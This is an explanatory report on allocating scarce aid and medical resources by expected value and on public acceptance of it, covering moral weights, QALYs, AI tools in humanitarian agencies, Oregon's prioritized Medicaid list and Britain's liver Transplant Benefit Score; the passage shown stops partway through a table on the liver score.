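# Would the public accept an AI that allocates aid by expected value?

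## What it means to allocate aid by expected value

Humanitarian agencies, health services and welfare offices rarely have enough for everyone who qualifies, so they must decide who gets help first and who gets none. One way is to estimate how much good each use of the money would do, and fund the uses that would do the most. Some committees and economists already work this way. An advanced AI could do it for far more choices at once, either by advising officials or by deciding in their place. Even if its estimates were more accurate, the people who depend on the aid and the public that pays for it might not accept the result.

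No AI that allocates aid by expected value runs at scale. Evidence about how people would respond to one comes from related cases, such as formulas that ration medical treatment, scores that rank patients for organ transplants, algorithms that select poor households for cash aid, and experiments on trust in advice from machines. Most rest on a few ideas that are simple to state.

The *expected value* of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. *Cost-effectiveness* is the expected benefit per unit of money spent or, inversely, the cost per unit of benefit. A cost-effective programme achieves more per dollar than the alternatives, even if it is expensive overall. Aid agencies know the idea well. The International Rescue Committee (IRC, 2026), which works across 40 countries, says it accounts for 25% of the aid sector's cost analyses.

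### Three ways to spend $1 million

Suppose an agency has $1 million and measures success in deaths averted. Programme A will avert 200 deaths for certain. Programme B has a 10% chance of averting 3,000 deaths and a 90% chance of averting none. B's expected value is 0.1 × 3,000 + 0.9 × 0 = 300 deaths averted, 50% more than A's. An allocator that maximises expected value therefore picks B, even though there is a 90% chance that B will avert no deaths and the 200 people A would have saved will die.

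Whether that is reckless depends partly on how often the agency makes such choices. A single B beats a single A one time in ten. An agency that backs twenty independent Bs instead of twenty As comes out ahead if at least two succeed, which happens about 61% of the time. With a hundred of each, it comes out ahead about 88% of the time. A large and patient funder can therefore rely on expected value in a way that a small charity with one grant to make cannot. But this advantage depends heavily on the programmes being independent. Programmes in one region can fail together when a war spreads or a government closes a border, so backing many of them gives less protection.

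Real figures are also much less certain than these. The Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, estimated that the United States spends about $2,150 in aid per life saved from tuberculosis, and either $3,883 or $2,188 per life saved from HIV, depending on the method. The higher HIV figure comes from applying the death rate of untreated HIV to the number of patients on American-funded drugs. The lower one comes from comparing adult mortality over time in countries with and without the American programme. The two HIV figures differ by a factor of almost 1.8, more than the gap between A and B. An allocator could therefore reverse its ranking of two programmes because an analyst switched methods.

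A third programme, C, averts 125 deaths in a remote, poorer district where everything costs more to deliver. It ranks last if every death averted counts equally, but many people would still hesitate to turn the district down. One way to include that hesitation in the calculation is a *moral weight*, a number for how much one kind of benefit, or a benefit to one kind of person, counts relative to another. If a death averted in the poor district counts 1.6 times as much as one elsewhere, C scores 125 × 1.6 = 200 and matches A. It would need a weight of 2.4 to match B.

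| Programme | Possible result of $1 million | Expected deaths averted | Cost per expected death averted | Score with a weight of 1.6 on C's district |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 deaths averted, for certain | 200 | $5,000 | 200 |
| B | 3,000 with probability 10%, otherwise none | 300 | $3,333 | 300 |
| C | 125 deaths averted, for certain | 125 | $8,000 | 200 |

The usual reason for such a weight is *priority to the worse off*, which means counting a given benefit for more when it goes to someone who has less. Data on mortality or transport costs can't show that 1.6 is the right number, so someone has to choose it.

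### The weights nobody wrote down

Leaving out the moral weight is still a choice, because an unweighted count of deaths gives every death a weight of 1. The people of C's district lose under that weight, as they would under any other that is too low for them.

The unit of measurement also affects how much weight each person receives. Health economists often count *quality-adjusted life years*, or QALYs, where one QALY is one year of life multiplied by a health score from 0 (dead) to 1 (full health). Suppose A mostly saves people of about 65, who would live another 15 years at a health score of 0.8, and C mostly saves small children, who would live another 50 years at 0.9. A then yields 200 × 12 = 2,400 QALYs and C yields 125 × 45 = 5,625, so C now ranks above A, although neither programme has changed. Counting deaths favours older people more than counting years does, so an agency that adopts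 either unit is deciding how much age should matter, perhaps without noticing.

Formal models can also contain implicit value judgments. In the basic model of *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026), each person has a welfare score between 0 and 1, aid raises it by a fixed amount up to the ceiling of 1, and the administrator spends a fixed budget to maximize the total gain. If the fixed amount is 0.2, someone at 0.1 and someone at 0.7 gain equally, so the administrator has no reason to help the first before the second. Only people above 0.8 get lower priority, because the ceiling limits their gain. This is a convenient assumption for proving a theorem, but as a policy it would mean indifference between helping the destitute and helping the fairly comfortable.

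People who allocate aid with spreadsheets also leave some goals out of the calculation. After the United States dismantled its development agency, USAID, in 2025, the economist Caitlin Tulloch and several colleagues set out to advise private donors on which of the abandoned programmes to rescue. They began with 22,724 funding commitments, according to The Public's Radio's *A matchmaking service with a twist*. They removed projects on biodiversity and on the work environment, kept only those in lower-income countries, and still had 2,000 rows worth $9 billion. A survey of programme staff and a quick check on efficiency cut the list to 54 projects needing almost $96.5 million. Tulloch said that the discarded objectives were not bad, only outside the purpose of the exercise, but each filter in effect gave everything it removed a moral weight of zero.

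### Acceptance, fairness and legitimacy

In its loosest sense, *acceptance* means that people go along with a decision, whatever their reasons. For example, they take the food, keep donating or do not protest. *Perceived fairness* is the narrower judgement that an outcome, or the way it was reached, is fair. *Legitimacy* is the most demanding of the three, since it means that even people who lose by a decision accept that the body or system has the right to make it. A football supporter may think a penalty unfair and still accept that the referee was entitled to award it.

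In humanitarian work, acceptance in the loose sense is almost worthless as evidence, because a hungry family may queue where an algorithm sends it without endorsing the algorithm. Jeannie Annan, who leads research at the IRC, points out that people caught in a war or disaster are the least able to refuse a technology, dispute its mistakes or go elsewhere, though she argues for wider use of AI (Annan (2026), *I'm a humanitarian leader who's all in on AI. Here's why*).

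It also matters whose views an inquiry collects. Suppose the agency funds B and B fails. Donors who gave in order to back long shots may accept the failure, but taxpayers who read that $1 million achieved nothing may not. The people A would have reached have lost the most and may never learn that they were considered, while the residents of C's district know only that help went elsewhere again. Surveys already show a gap between those who run aid and those who get it. In 2025, 67% of practitioners rated their own targeting of the people in most urgent need as good or excellent, against 51% of aid recipients, according to evaluation figures in the Lowy Institute's *The aid system is doing less with less*. But a survey of recipients leaves out the people the agencies turned away, and their views are the real test of legitimacy.

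### Objections to the goal, the decider and the process

People often conflate different complaints about allocating aid by formula, but distinguishing them helps because they call for different remedies. The National's newspaper essay *Should we trust AI with humanitarian aid?* (2026) contains an example of each.

An objection to the goal is about what the allocator maximises. Everyone in the aid world agrees on saving lives, but according to the essay, "life-saving" takes on incompatible meanings when there isn't enough aid for everyone. The *Collective NGO Statement on Release of the 2026 Global Humanitarian Overview* (2025) quotes the UN's emergency relief chief describing the same dilemma as a choice between "saving lives today and giving people any chance at a future tomorrow". Someone who thinks the agency should prioritise people's futures will dislike a formula that minimises deaths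 today, whether a person or a machine runs it.

An objection to the decider is about the machine itself, and it would remain even if the algorithm made exactly the choices a good official would. The essay argues that a human who does the cruel arithmetic at least feels its weight, whereas an algorithm can triage millions "without itself hurting".

An objection to the process is a complaint that people got no explanation, no say or no way to appeal. The essay describes two Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh. Razia lost her place on a food register by mistake, and a chatbot passed her case to a person, who restored her place within the day. The system cut off aid to Azmat, who is elderly and could not update the required biometric record, and there was no person to appeal to. Neither case involved a dispute about what aid is for. The CHS Alliance's *Humanitarian Accountability Report 2026* (2026)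 treats accountability to people in crisis as a question of power, starting with who shapes the decisions. On that view, an appeal desk would have helped Azmat but would not have resolved the whole complaint.

An agency that misunderstands why people object to its formula will fix the wrong problem. Putting a person in charge of the same formula won't satisfy people who reject its goal. Azmat had nobody to call, and a better goal would not have changed that.

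### What AI does in aid agencies in late 2026

Agencies are adopting AI as their funding collapses. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) reports that aid from the main donor governments fell by 23.1% in real terms in 2025, and humanitarian aid by 35.8%. It also reports that the UN's appeals for 2026 identify 239 million people in need and aim to reach 135 million of them, with a fallback core plan for 87 million. Even the larger target leaves out more than 100 million people. Devex's *UN races on AI as budgets shrink and risks mount* counts more than 700 AI pilot projects across the UN in 2024–2025.

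Most of the working tools forecast need, position supplies or speed up delivery. In April, the World Food Programme (WFP), the UN's food agency, relaunched HungerMap Live with predictive modelling for more than 50 countries, according to UN News' *New food alert platform helps humanitarians combat hunger* (2026). Another WFP tool, SCOUT, helps planners decide where to buy food, where to store it and how to move it. The WFP says SCOUT shortens emergency supply planning from two weeks to one day, and its *5 innovations transforming how WFP delivers food assistance* puts the savings at $6.2 million in 18 months. Geo News' *Humanitarians look to put the AI in aid* (2026) describes trucks that drivers can steer remotely through dangerous areas, with field trials due in Uganda in 2028. It also describes software that searches phone data for signs of people fleeing in large numbers and satellite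 images for damaged buildings.

The AI tools that the International Rescue Committee (IRC, 2026) lists mostly provide information and services. They include assistants for teachers and for the staff who answer refugees' questions, tools to help diagnose diseases such as mpox, and climate forecasts that let households prepare before a disaster. In a six-month trial of its question-answering assistant, the share of answers that passed staff review rose from 52% to 77%. Annan recounts that because roughly one answer in four still failed, the IRC had a human check every response, even though the assistant had no power to grant or refuse anything.

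No humanitarian agency appears to let an AI choose between recipients or programmes by explicit cost-effectiveness. WFP comes closest in Somalia, where it reaches one in ten of the people who need help. HungerMap Live helps staff there decide which communities come first, and it pointed them to Burhakaba, where the agency then gave food to 48,000 people, according to allAfrica's *In Somalia, AI Is Helping Deliver Food to Hungry Families* (2026). But the platform forecasts where hunger will worsen, not where a dollar would avert the most deaths, and these can be different districts, as with A and C. WFP's acting director in Mali says that another tool, which detects people registered twice, "doesn't decide who gets assistance" (World Food Programme's *Every meal counts*). Togo's government did let an algorithm rank households for cash using their phone data, but it ranked them by predicted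 poverty, without estimating benefit per dollar.

Edouard Legoupil, a data scientist at the UN refugee agency, UNHCR, describes its budget process as "explicitly not 'formulaic'". His *UNHCR Portfolio Analysis* nevertheless presents an experimental simulation that compares ways of dividing a country budget among 16 areas of work, including a split suggested by an AI. The simulation estimates what spending achieves from how far past projects moved towards their own targets. This is a weak basis for the estimates, because an office that sets itself easy targets will look effective.

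### Should an agency hand over the choice?

The argument for allocating aid this way is that it saves more lives. If B really would save 100 more lives than A in expectation, an agency that picks A out of habit should expect 100 more deaths, and it makes hundreds of such choices a year. Tulloch's team had only weeks before the abandoned programmes closed for good, and it was reading 2,000 descriptions by hand. Nowak holds that agencies cannot set priorities manually on this scale with today's budgets. Legoupil, who is concerned more with legitimacy than speed, argues that an agency can explain a clear formula to donors and to the communities it serves, which should reduce suspicion of favouritism, and that a formula can guarantee a minimum for unglamorous work such as child protection when money runs short.

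An essay in The National objects that choosing among rival meanings of "life-saving" is a moral act and impossible to code into an algorithm. Taken literally, that is wrong, because a weight of 1.6 takes one line of code, and the essay concedes that aid workers already run "a kind of AI" by hand, with severity scores and spreadsheets. Its better point is that the code gives no reason for preferring 1.6 to 1 or 2.4, and that people can mistake a number on a screen for a finding when it is somebody's opinion. Writing the weights down where people can dispute them would address much of this worry, but it would not satisfy readers who think that a decision about who lives should trouble whoever makes it.

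Nowak's own proposal shows how hard it is to separate ethical priorities from cost-effectiveness. AllotNet is a small model meant to learn from many people's choices how much weight to give each of seven ethical criteria. Nowak designed it this way for fear of a "cold cost-effectiveness" under which the most vulnerable are judged not worth helping. But a planner then pairs each household with possible aid packages and ranks the pairs by how much weighted need each closes per dollar, so a household in desperate need can rank below one whose lesser need is cheaper to meet. The system may only build a queue for human review and may never reject anyone, but with a fixed budget, the people at the bottom of the queue still go without aid. The system remains a proposal, and Nowak has trained the model only on an invented population.

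The two camps disagree most directly about forgotten crises. Legoupil expects a formula to help them, because standard indicators of need would offset the pull of famous emergencies. The National expects AI to make their neglect worse, because a system that learns from past spending will learn that neglected places are low priority. Both could be right, since they describe different systems. A formula based on need and on weights set by people could move money towards a neglected district, while a model that learns its priorities from old budgets would tend to repeat them. People in that district might find it hard to tell which kind of system had led to a refusal of aid.

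## Oregon's ranking of medical treatments by cost-effectiveness

In 1987 Oregon's legislature stopped paying for most organ transplants under Medicaid, the health insurance that the federal and state governments fund for people on low incomes. Later that year Coby Howard, a seven-year-old boy with leukaemia, needed a bone marrow transplant that Medicaid no longer covered. He died in December, amid heavy publicity. Perry and Hotze (2011), in *Oregon's Experiment with Prioritizing Public Health Care Services*, say his case helped spur John Kitzhaber, an emergency doctor and president of the state senate, to act.

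A state can save money on Medicaid by dropping people from the programme, paying doctors less or covering fewer treatments. According to Bodenheimer (1997), in *The Oregon Health Plan*, Kitzhaber thought dropping people was the worst option and believed that low fees were already driving doctors away, which left covering fewer treatments. A 1989 law promised Medicaid to everyone below the federal poverty line, only 57% of whom had previously qualified, and set up a Health Services Commission of eleven volunteers to rank treatments by importance. The legislature would then decide how far down the ranking to fund treatments with the money available, but it could not change their order.

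DiPrete and Coffman, two officials who worked on the plan, recall in *A Brief History of Health Services Prioritization in Oregon* that the commission found no precedent anywhere in the world, so it started with a formula.

### The formula and where its numbers came from

The commission paired each medical condition with a treatment, which produced about 1,600 pairs, and calculated a ratio for each:

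**cost-effectiveness ratio = C / (NB × D)**

C is the cost of the treatment. NB, the net benefit, is the average improvement in the patient's health score, the same 0-to-1 score that QALYs use. D is the number of years the improvement lasts. NB × D is therefore the number of QALYs gained, and the ratio is the cost per QALY. Pairs with lower ratios ranked higher.

Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) critically examined the method in a 1992 evaluation. Terdal (2024) presented that evaluation to Oregon's legislators again in *Support for SB1508, banning Quality Adjusted Life Years in the Prioritized List*. One of the OTA's examples is surgery for chronic ear infection. Panels of clinicians estimated how patients would be faring after five years with and without treatment, and members of the public scored each state of health.

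| State after five years | Health score | Probability without surgery | Probability with surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect health | 1 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Ear pain or trouble hearing | 0.783 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Limited recreation and trouble learning or remembering | 0.571 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Dead | 0 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| **Expected health score** | | **0.721** | **0.962** |

The net benefit is 0.962 − 0.721 = 0.241. The commission assumed the benefit would last 69 years, for a total of 16.63 QALYs. Surgery cost $1,500, so each QALY cost about $90.

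The example also shows how much such a figure can depend on one estimate. The clinicians thought that 15% of untreated patients would be dead within five years, which is startlingly high for an ear infection. If the true figure were 1%, the same as with surgery, and the other 14% were healthy, the net benefit would fall to 0.101 and the cost per QALY would rise to about $215. The formula also favoured the young, as counting QALYs usually does. The commission fixed life expectancy at 75, so treating a condition that typically begins at 65 could be credited with at most ten years of benefit.

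To gather the public's views, the commission held 12 hearings, at which about 275 people testified. It also had volunteers run about 50 focus groups around the state (the OTA counted 47), which roughly 1,000 people attended, and it commissioned a telephone survey of 1,001 Oregonians. The focus groups were a poor sample of the people whose care was at stake. Bodenheimer reports that two thirds of those attending provided health care and only 5% were on Medicaid.

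Only the survey results were used directly in the formula. Interviewers asked people to imagine living permanently with each of 29 symptoms and limitations and to rate it from 0, "as bad as death", to 100, good health. Some of the results were very odd. On average, stomach aches, vomiting or diarrhoea took 0.370 off the health score, about as much as needing a wheelchair or walker (0.373), while losing consciousness from seizures, blackouts or coma took off only 0.114. More than a third of the responses were inconsistent, according to the OTA.

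### Tooth caps and appendectomies

Oregon published the first ranking in May 1990, and the commission itself rejected it. DiPrete and Coffman say it conflicted substantially with the judgement of every commissioner, doctor or not. Correcting a bite misaligned by thumb-sucking, for instance, ranked above moderately effective treatments for very serious conditions. Perry and Hotze report that, under this ranking, Oregon might have covered tooth caps but not emergency surgery for appendicitis.

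A small benefit can outrank saving a life even when the arithmetic is correct. An appendectomy cost $122 per QALY, according to lecture notes by the health economist Samuel Baker (Baker (1999), in *Cost-Effectiveness Articles*). The other figures below are invented to illustrate how such a ranking can arise.

| Treatment | Cost | Gain in health score | Years of benefit | QALYs gained | Cost per QALY |
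|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tooth cap | $40 | 0.1 | 4 | 0.4 | $100 |
| Appendectomy | $5,490 | 0.9 | 50 | 45 | $122 |
| Correcting a thumb-sucker's bite | $600 | 0.02 | 60 | 1.2 | $500 |
| Treatment that saves one in four people with a fatal illness | $30,000 | 0.2 | 20 | 4 | $7,500 |

In this example, one appendectomy costs as much as 137 tooth caps. The caps together yield about 55 QALYs and the appendectomy yields 45, so an allocator that maximises QALYs should fund the tooth caps.

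The commission gave up the formula and started again from 17 broad categories of care. The commissioners scored each category from 1 to 10 on its value to society, its value to a person who might need it, and whether a basic health package had to include it. They compared and argued over their scores, then revised them. Treatments that prevent death from an acute illness and restore full health came first, followed by maternity care. Infertility services came fifteenth, and treatments that do little or nothing came last. Within each category, the commission ranked pairs of conditions and treatments by net benefit, leaving cost out. Finally, it went through the list line by line and moved items by hand.

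Staff thought these last adjustments had affected about a quarter of the items, but the OTA found that 53% had moved by at least 25 places and 24% by at least 100. The final 1991 list had 709 items, and the legislature agreed to pay for the first 587. The final review had moved 30 treatments above that cutoff and 30 below it.

### Was it the data or the goal?

The *rule of rescue* is the duty people feel to save a person in immediate danger, whatever the cost. The physician David Hadorn argued in 1991 that cost-effectiveness analysis fundamentally conflicts with this duty. If Hadorn was right, better data would not have made Oregon's first list acceptable, because people would still have refused to let a patient die so that others could get dental care.

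David Eddy, another physician and an expert on cost-effectiveness, was less ready to give up on the method. As Baker summarises it, Eddy argued that a formula is useless if people accept its results only when they already agree with them, and that critics had overlooked the costs. They were shocked that tooth caps ranked nearly as high as surgery for an ectopic pregnancy, a life-threatening emergency, but the choice was between one such operation and capping 105 broken teeth. Eddy did find many faults in how Oregon applied the method. The categories lumped together very different patients, and some estimates of outcomes and durations were wrong. According to *Cost Containment in Oregon*, a letter to the medical journal JAMA, Eddy also blamed errors in the cost data.

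Eddy also addressed the rule of rescue. The survey had asked only how bad an illness would be for the respondent, but people are also glad when others get life-saving care. Eddy called this missing value "vicarious utility" and proposed new survey questions to measure it, so that the formula could include the wish to rescue people instead of conflicting with it.

Eddy's complaints about the data have a lot of merit. Nobody should ration medicine using a scale that rates stomach aches as three times as bad as seizures. But correcting the scale would not remove the problem with dental treatment, which can arise whenever a cheap treatment gives a small benefit to enough patients.

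*Individual utilities are inconsistent with rationing choices* (1996) tested this disagreement. Economics students first rated three states of health. The researchers then used each student's ratings to construct choices between treating different groups of patients, so that the student should have been indifferent. Instead, the students' choices implied that treating severely ill people was worth between ten and 100,000 times more than their ratings had suggested. This supports Hadorn, since the gap is far too large to blame on a few bad estimates. The experiment also failed to find the stable number for vicarious utility that Eddy's revised formula would need. The students' choices were inconsistent with each other, and a treatment that seemed ten times more beneficial in one scenario seemed a hundred times more beneficial in others.

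Still, "rule of rescue" is a slightly misleading name for what went wrong in Oregon, because the patients on the commission's list were statistics rather than identifiable people like Coby Howard. The commissioners seem to have rejected the idea that enough small benefits can add up to more than a life. The formula's health score does register how bad a condition is, but it allows large numbers and low prices to outweigh severity. DiPrete and Coffman are therefore not quite right that the formula could measure the cost of remedying a condition but not the importance of treating it.

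This was mainly an objection to the goal. No machine was involved, and the process was unusually open.

### A test for everyone or more lives saved

People may also reject the most cost-effective option when every benefit is a life saved. Ubel, DeKay and colleagues (1996), in *Cost-effectiveness analysis in a setting of budget constraints*, asked prospective jurors, medical ethicists and specialists in medical decision-making to choose between two colon cancer tests. The budget could cover either a cheap test for the whole population, which would save 1,000 lives, or a better, more expensive test for half of it, which would save 1,100.

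The cheap test was chosen by 56% of the jurors, 53% of the ethicists and 41% of the decision experts, whose profession carries out cost-effectiveness analyses. Most of those who chose it cited fairness, though some thought that testing only half the population was politically impossible or that 100 extra lives were too few to justify it. They were in effect willing to give up 9% of the lives they could have saved so that nobody would be left out.

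In a follow-up, *Are preferences for equity over efficiency in health care allocation*, Ubel (2000) presented doctors and prospective jurors in Philadelphia with the same two tests but varied how many people each test could reach.

| Share of the population reached by the cheap test and the better test | Jurors choosing the cheap test | Doctors choosing the cheap test |
|---|---|---|
| 100% and 50% | 56% | 59% |
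| 90% and 40% | 28% | 38% |
| 50% and 25% | 27% | 26% |

Support among the jurors halved when the test could cover only 90% of people instead of everyone. If they had simply wanted to spread the benefit widely, a test for 90% should have been almost as attractive. They cared about universal coverage, and once that was impossible, most of them preferred to save more lives.

This matters for humanitarian aid, where the UN's appeals for 2026 did not aim to reach everyone in need. An expected-value allocator might meet less resistance there than in a national health service that promises care to everyone. But the respondents were choosing for strangers and were not at risk of being in the half that went without.

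### The disability ruling of 1992

Oregon needed a federal waiver from Medicaid's normal rules and applied for one in August 1991. A year later Louis Sullivan, the federal health secretary, refused the request. His department concluded that the list was based in substantial part on the premise that a disabled person's life is worth less than a non-disabled person's, which the new Americans with Disabilities Act did not allow.

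The main evidence was the telephone survey, which the department thought "quantifies stereotypic assumptions about persons with disabilities". People without a disability tend to underestimate how good life with one can be. The commission had also noticed that respondents who had experienced a problem rated it as less severe than those who had not. Oregon's lawyers replied that the survey had only a limited effect on the final list. But the state's own analysis showed that replacing the survey scores with a constant 0.5 would move more than 120 treatments by at least 30 places, and one by 161.

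A person who uses a wheelchair scored at most 1 − 0.373 = 0.627, so saving that person's life for 40 years would yield about 25 QALYs, against 40 for someone in full health. Oregon ranked treatments, not patients, so it never made that comparison, and a wheelchair user with appendicitis had the same claim to surgery as anyone else. The bias that worried the department could arise when a treatment saved people but left them disabled, because it would rank below one that cured them. The department also objected that Oregon would pay for liver transplants for cirrhosis unless alcohol had caused it, and would not pay for life support for the most premature babies.

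Bodenheimer calls the grounds for the ruling "somewhat questionable" and mentions a suspicion in Oregon that President Bush did not want to fight an election as the "rationing president". Baker reports a more substantive complaint from Robert Kaplan, who developed the health scores. Kaplan argued that without quality of life in the calculation, a treatment gets too little credit if it improves a disabled person's life but neither saves nor cures them. Removing the scores could therefore harm disabled people too. But many organisations of disabled people had written to Sullivan to oppose the plan. Their objection came up again over triage plans during the COVID-19 pandemic, and in 2024 Terdal, a volunteer health advocate, thanked an Oregon House committee for backing a bill to ban QALYs from the list.

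### A list that rarely refused anyone

The commission removed the survey data and ranked everything again. Bodenheimer reports that about 85% of the items ended up almost where they had been. A likely explanation, from DiPrete and Coffman, is that the commissioners now relied more on their own judgement and carried the public's values over from the earlier rounds. The Clinton administration approved the plan in March 1993, and it began in February 1994.

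The plan drew fierce criticism before it started. The health analyst Emily Friedman wrote that it "denies care only to the politically powerless poor". This was a fair point about legitimacy, since most of the people who designed and debated the list would never depend on it. Three years after the launch, however, Bodenheimer found few serious complaints. The plan had added more than 100,000 people to Medicaid, and existing members had gained dental care and transplants.

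Oregon's plan had also refused very little. Most treatments below the line did not work well, and the federal government resisted attempts to move the line. Managed care plans, which covered 87% of members and received a fixed sum per person, could also choose to pay for treatments below it. One approved a $75,000 bone marrow transplant for a nine-year-old with a brain tumour, although the treatment was unproven and fell below the line. Ten years after Coby Howard's death, the rule of rescue influenced decisions in the system that his death had helped to create. The savings were correspondingly small, at about 2%, according to research by the political scientist Jonathan Oberlander and colleagues cited in The Incidental Economist's *Blindly applying cost effectiveness to coverage decisions is dumb*. The calm of the 1990s is therefore weak evidence that people will accept rationing by rank.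 It mostly shows that they will accept a ranking that comes with more insurance and seldom denies them treatment.

In 2006 the commission went back to a formula, though of a very different kind. It assigned each treatment to one of nine categories and gave every category a weight:

| Category | Weight |
|---|---|
| Maternity and newborn care | 100 |
| Prevention and early detection | 95 |
| Management of chronic disease | 75 |
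| Reproductive services | 70 |
| Comfort care for the dying | 65 |
| Treatment of fatal conditions | 40 |
| Treatment of nonfatal conditions | 20 |
| Conditions that clear up by themselves | 5 |
| Inconsequential care | 1 |

The score is then

**weight × (sum of impact scores) × effectiveness × need for service**

The impact scores cover healthy life (0 to 10), suffering, effects on other people and the vulnerability of the group affected (0 to 5 each). Treatments for fatal and nonfatal conditions can earn up to 5 more points for preventing complications. Effectiveness is scored from 0 to 5, and need is the share of cases that require medical care after diagnosis. Cost is used only to break ties. Oregon Health Authority's *Prioritization Methodology* (2013) gives two examples. Schizophrenia scores 75 × (8 + 4 + 4 + 0) × 3 × 1 = 3,600, and a mild sprain scores 5 × (1 + 1 + 0 + 0) × 2 × 0.1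 = 2.

The moral weights are explicit here, and some are surprising. If all other scores are equal, contraception counts 1.75 times as much as surgery for appendicitis, which is classed as a fatal condition. In 1991 the commissioners had ranked rescue from acute fatal illness highest, so their own priorities were not fixed. The authority says that the commission had to adjust fewer than 5% of the results by hand, compared with over 70% under the previous method. This good fit is to be expected, since the commissioners chose the weights themselves. The change also mattered less than it might seem, because DiPrete and Coffman expected virtually the same treatments to remain unfunded.

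### What ends in January 2027

When the federal government renewed Oregon's waiver in 2022, it required the part that covers the list to end by 1 January 2027. According to a letter from the state's health director (Oregon Health Authority, 2026), federal officials said in January 2026 that Oregon may then no longer decide what to cover by "the ranked position of a treatment-condition pair relative to the funding line". The state will have to cover every medically necessary treatment within the categories of care in its Medicaid plan, as other states do.

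The list can remain in use as clinical guidance. The Health Evidence Review Commission, which now maintains it, will continue to review evidence in public and advise on which treatments are medically necessary for which conditions. *Notice of Intent* (Wilson, 2026) sets out the draft plan for the change. Of the list's 641 lines, 470 are funded in 2026, and everything on those lines will stay covered. The commission has reviewed the remaining lines for medically necessary treatments that Oregon had refused to fund. As a result, members with tension headaches or fibromyalgia will gain coverage, according to the Oregon Health Authority's *Oregon Health Plan (OHP) Benefit Update Project*. The state expects the additions to raise its payments to health plans by only 0.7%, which suggests that the funding cutoff was no longer saving much money.

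Six of the 11 members of a state work group voted in 2025 to keep Oregon's prioritized list intact if the law allowed, according to COHO's *Work Group Mounts Effort to Save Oregon's Prioritized List*. COHO, which represents the organisations that run Medicaid care in Oregon, quotes two defenders of the list, both senior doctors at these organisations. Amy Burns of AllCare credited the list with controlling costs and keeping coverage the same across the state. Jeanne Savage of Trillium feared that politicians would now decide what to cover, and wanted clinicians to make "evidence-based, tough decisions" instead. Neither called for a return to ranking by cost per QALY, which the commission had abandoned 35 years earlier.

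## Britain's algorithm for donated livers

Oregon's commissioners ranked treatments, but whenever a donor dies, a transplant service must choose between patients who need the same operation. Since March 2018, NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation in the United Kingdom, has used a formula called the Transplant Benefit Score to allocate many donated livers. When a liver becomes available, a computer scores the eligible adults on the national waiting list, and the patient with the highest score gets the first offer.

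The score estimates how much longer each patient would live with that particular liver than without it. This is an expected-value calculation, but the scarce resource is livers rather than money, so cost plays no part. In *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, Allen, Taylor and colleagues say they believe the scheme is the first to offer organs based on a statistical prediction of benefit.

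### Need, utility and benefit

Before 2018, livers went to transplant centres by geographical zone, and each centre gave priority to the patients it thought needed one most. The designers of the national scheme considered three goals, which the British Liver Trust, a charity, has explained to patients. Ranking by need puts the sickest people first. Ranking by utility puts first the people who would live longest after a transplant. Ranking by benefit looks at the difference a transplant would make. Three invented patients show how the goals diverge:

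| Patient | Days alive without a transplant | Days alive with one | Gain | First under |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 60 | 900 | 840 | need |
| Y | 300 | 1,550 | 1,250 | benefit |
| Z | 1,000 | 1,700 | 700 | utility |

Ranking by utility gives the worst result of the three methods here, though it sounds efficient. If Z gets the only liver, the three patients live a total of 60 + 300 + 1,700 = 2,060 days. The total is 2,200 days if X gets it and 2,610 if Y does. If the predictions are right, ranking by benefit always produces the largest total for a single liver.

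That condition is hard to meet, because a benefit score has to predict both who will die without a transplant and how long someone will live after one. The Trust notes that doctors can predict the first fairly well but struggle with the second. Ranking by need is also easier to explain, and most countries do it.

### How the score works

The score comes from two statistical models. The first, M1, predicts survival on the waiting list, and the second, M2, predicts survival after a transplant. Together they use 21 facts about the patient, such as age, disease and blood test results, and seven about the donor. For each day of the next five years, a model estimates the probability that the patient will still be alive, and the sum of those probabilities is the expected number of days alive, up to a maximum of 1,826. The score is then

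**Transplant Benefit Score = M2 − M1**

For example, if 85% of recipients survive for five years and the deaths are spread evenly over that time, M2 is about 0.925 × 1,826 = 1,689 days.

The formula covers only livers from donors who died after a brain injury. Livers from donors whose hearts stopped first go to a nearby centre, where doctors choose the recipient. Children and people whose livers have suddenly failed have separate, faster routes. Patients with rarer problems, such as unbearable itching, are ranked by waiting time for a random 10% of the remaining livers. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, surgeons carried out 6,623 transplants from deceased donors in the scheme's first seven and a half years. Only 2,389 of the livers, just over a third, went to patients with chronic liver disease or liver cancer through a personal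 offer.

Doctors can also turn down an offer. One patient received 34 offers, though the median was two. But a doctor who thinks a patient's score is too low cannot raise it.

### Why older patients come first

An allocator that maximises years of life ought to favour the young, as Oregon's first formula did. Britain's favours the old. Researchers in Edinburgh demonstrated this in 2024 by modelling scores for 1,808 people with chronic liver disease, using records from the Scottish transplant unit and some synthetic data. On the standard measures of severity, patients aged 60 or over were no sicker than those aged 25 to 49. The median predictions were nevertheless very different:

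| | Aged 60 or over | Aged 25 to 49 | Older minus younger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days alive without a transplant (M1) | 263 | 861 | −598 |
| Days alive with a transplant (M2) | 1,599 | 1,573 | 26 |
| Gain (M2 − M1) | 1,336 | 712 | 624 |

The study's median scores were 1,317 and 706. These differ slightly from the gains above because the median of a set of differences need not equal the difference between two medians. On either calculation, the older group gains nearly twice as much.

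Of the older patients' 624-day lead, 598 days come from M1, which predicts that they will die sooner without a transplant. Only 26 come from the prediction that they will live longer with one. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, a 2020 paper for the scheme's advisers, found the same pattern in newer data. The patient's age was a statistically significant predictor of survival on the list but not of survival after a transplant.

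Age almost certainly affects how long people live after a transplant, but it seems to make no difference in the models because they stop counting at five years. Most recipients of any age live that long, so a 30-year-old with decades ahead gets about the same credit as a 65-year-old. In *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues conclude that the formula mostly measures need, although its supposed advantage was that it also included life after the operation. They quote the developers' explanation that five years of follow-up data were readily available and longer records were not.

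Suppose an older recipient lives for 12 years after the transplant and a younger one for 25. These lifespans are invented, but survival without a transplant stays at the published medians of 0.7 and 2.4 years.

| Years counted | Older patient's gain | Younger patient's gain | Who ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (published medians) | 3.7 years | 1.9 years | Older |
| 10 | 9.3 years | 7.6 years | Older |
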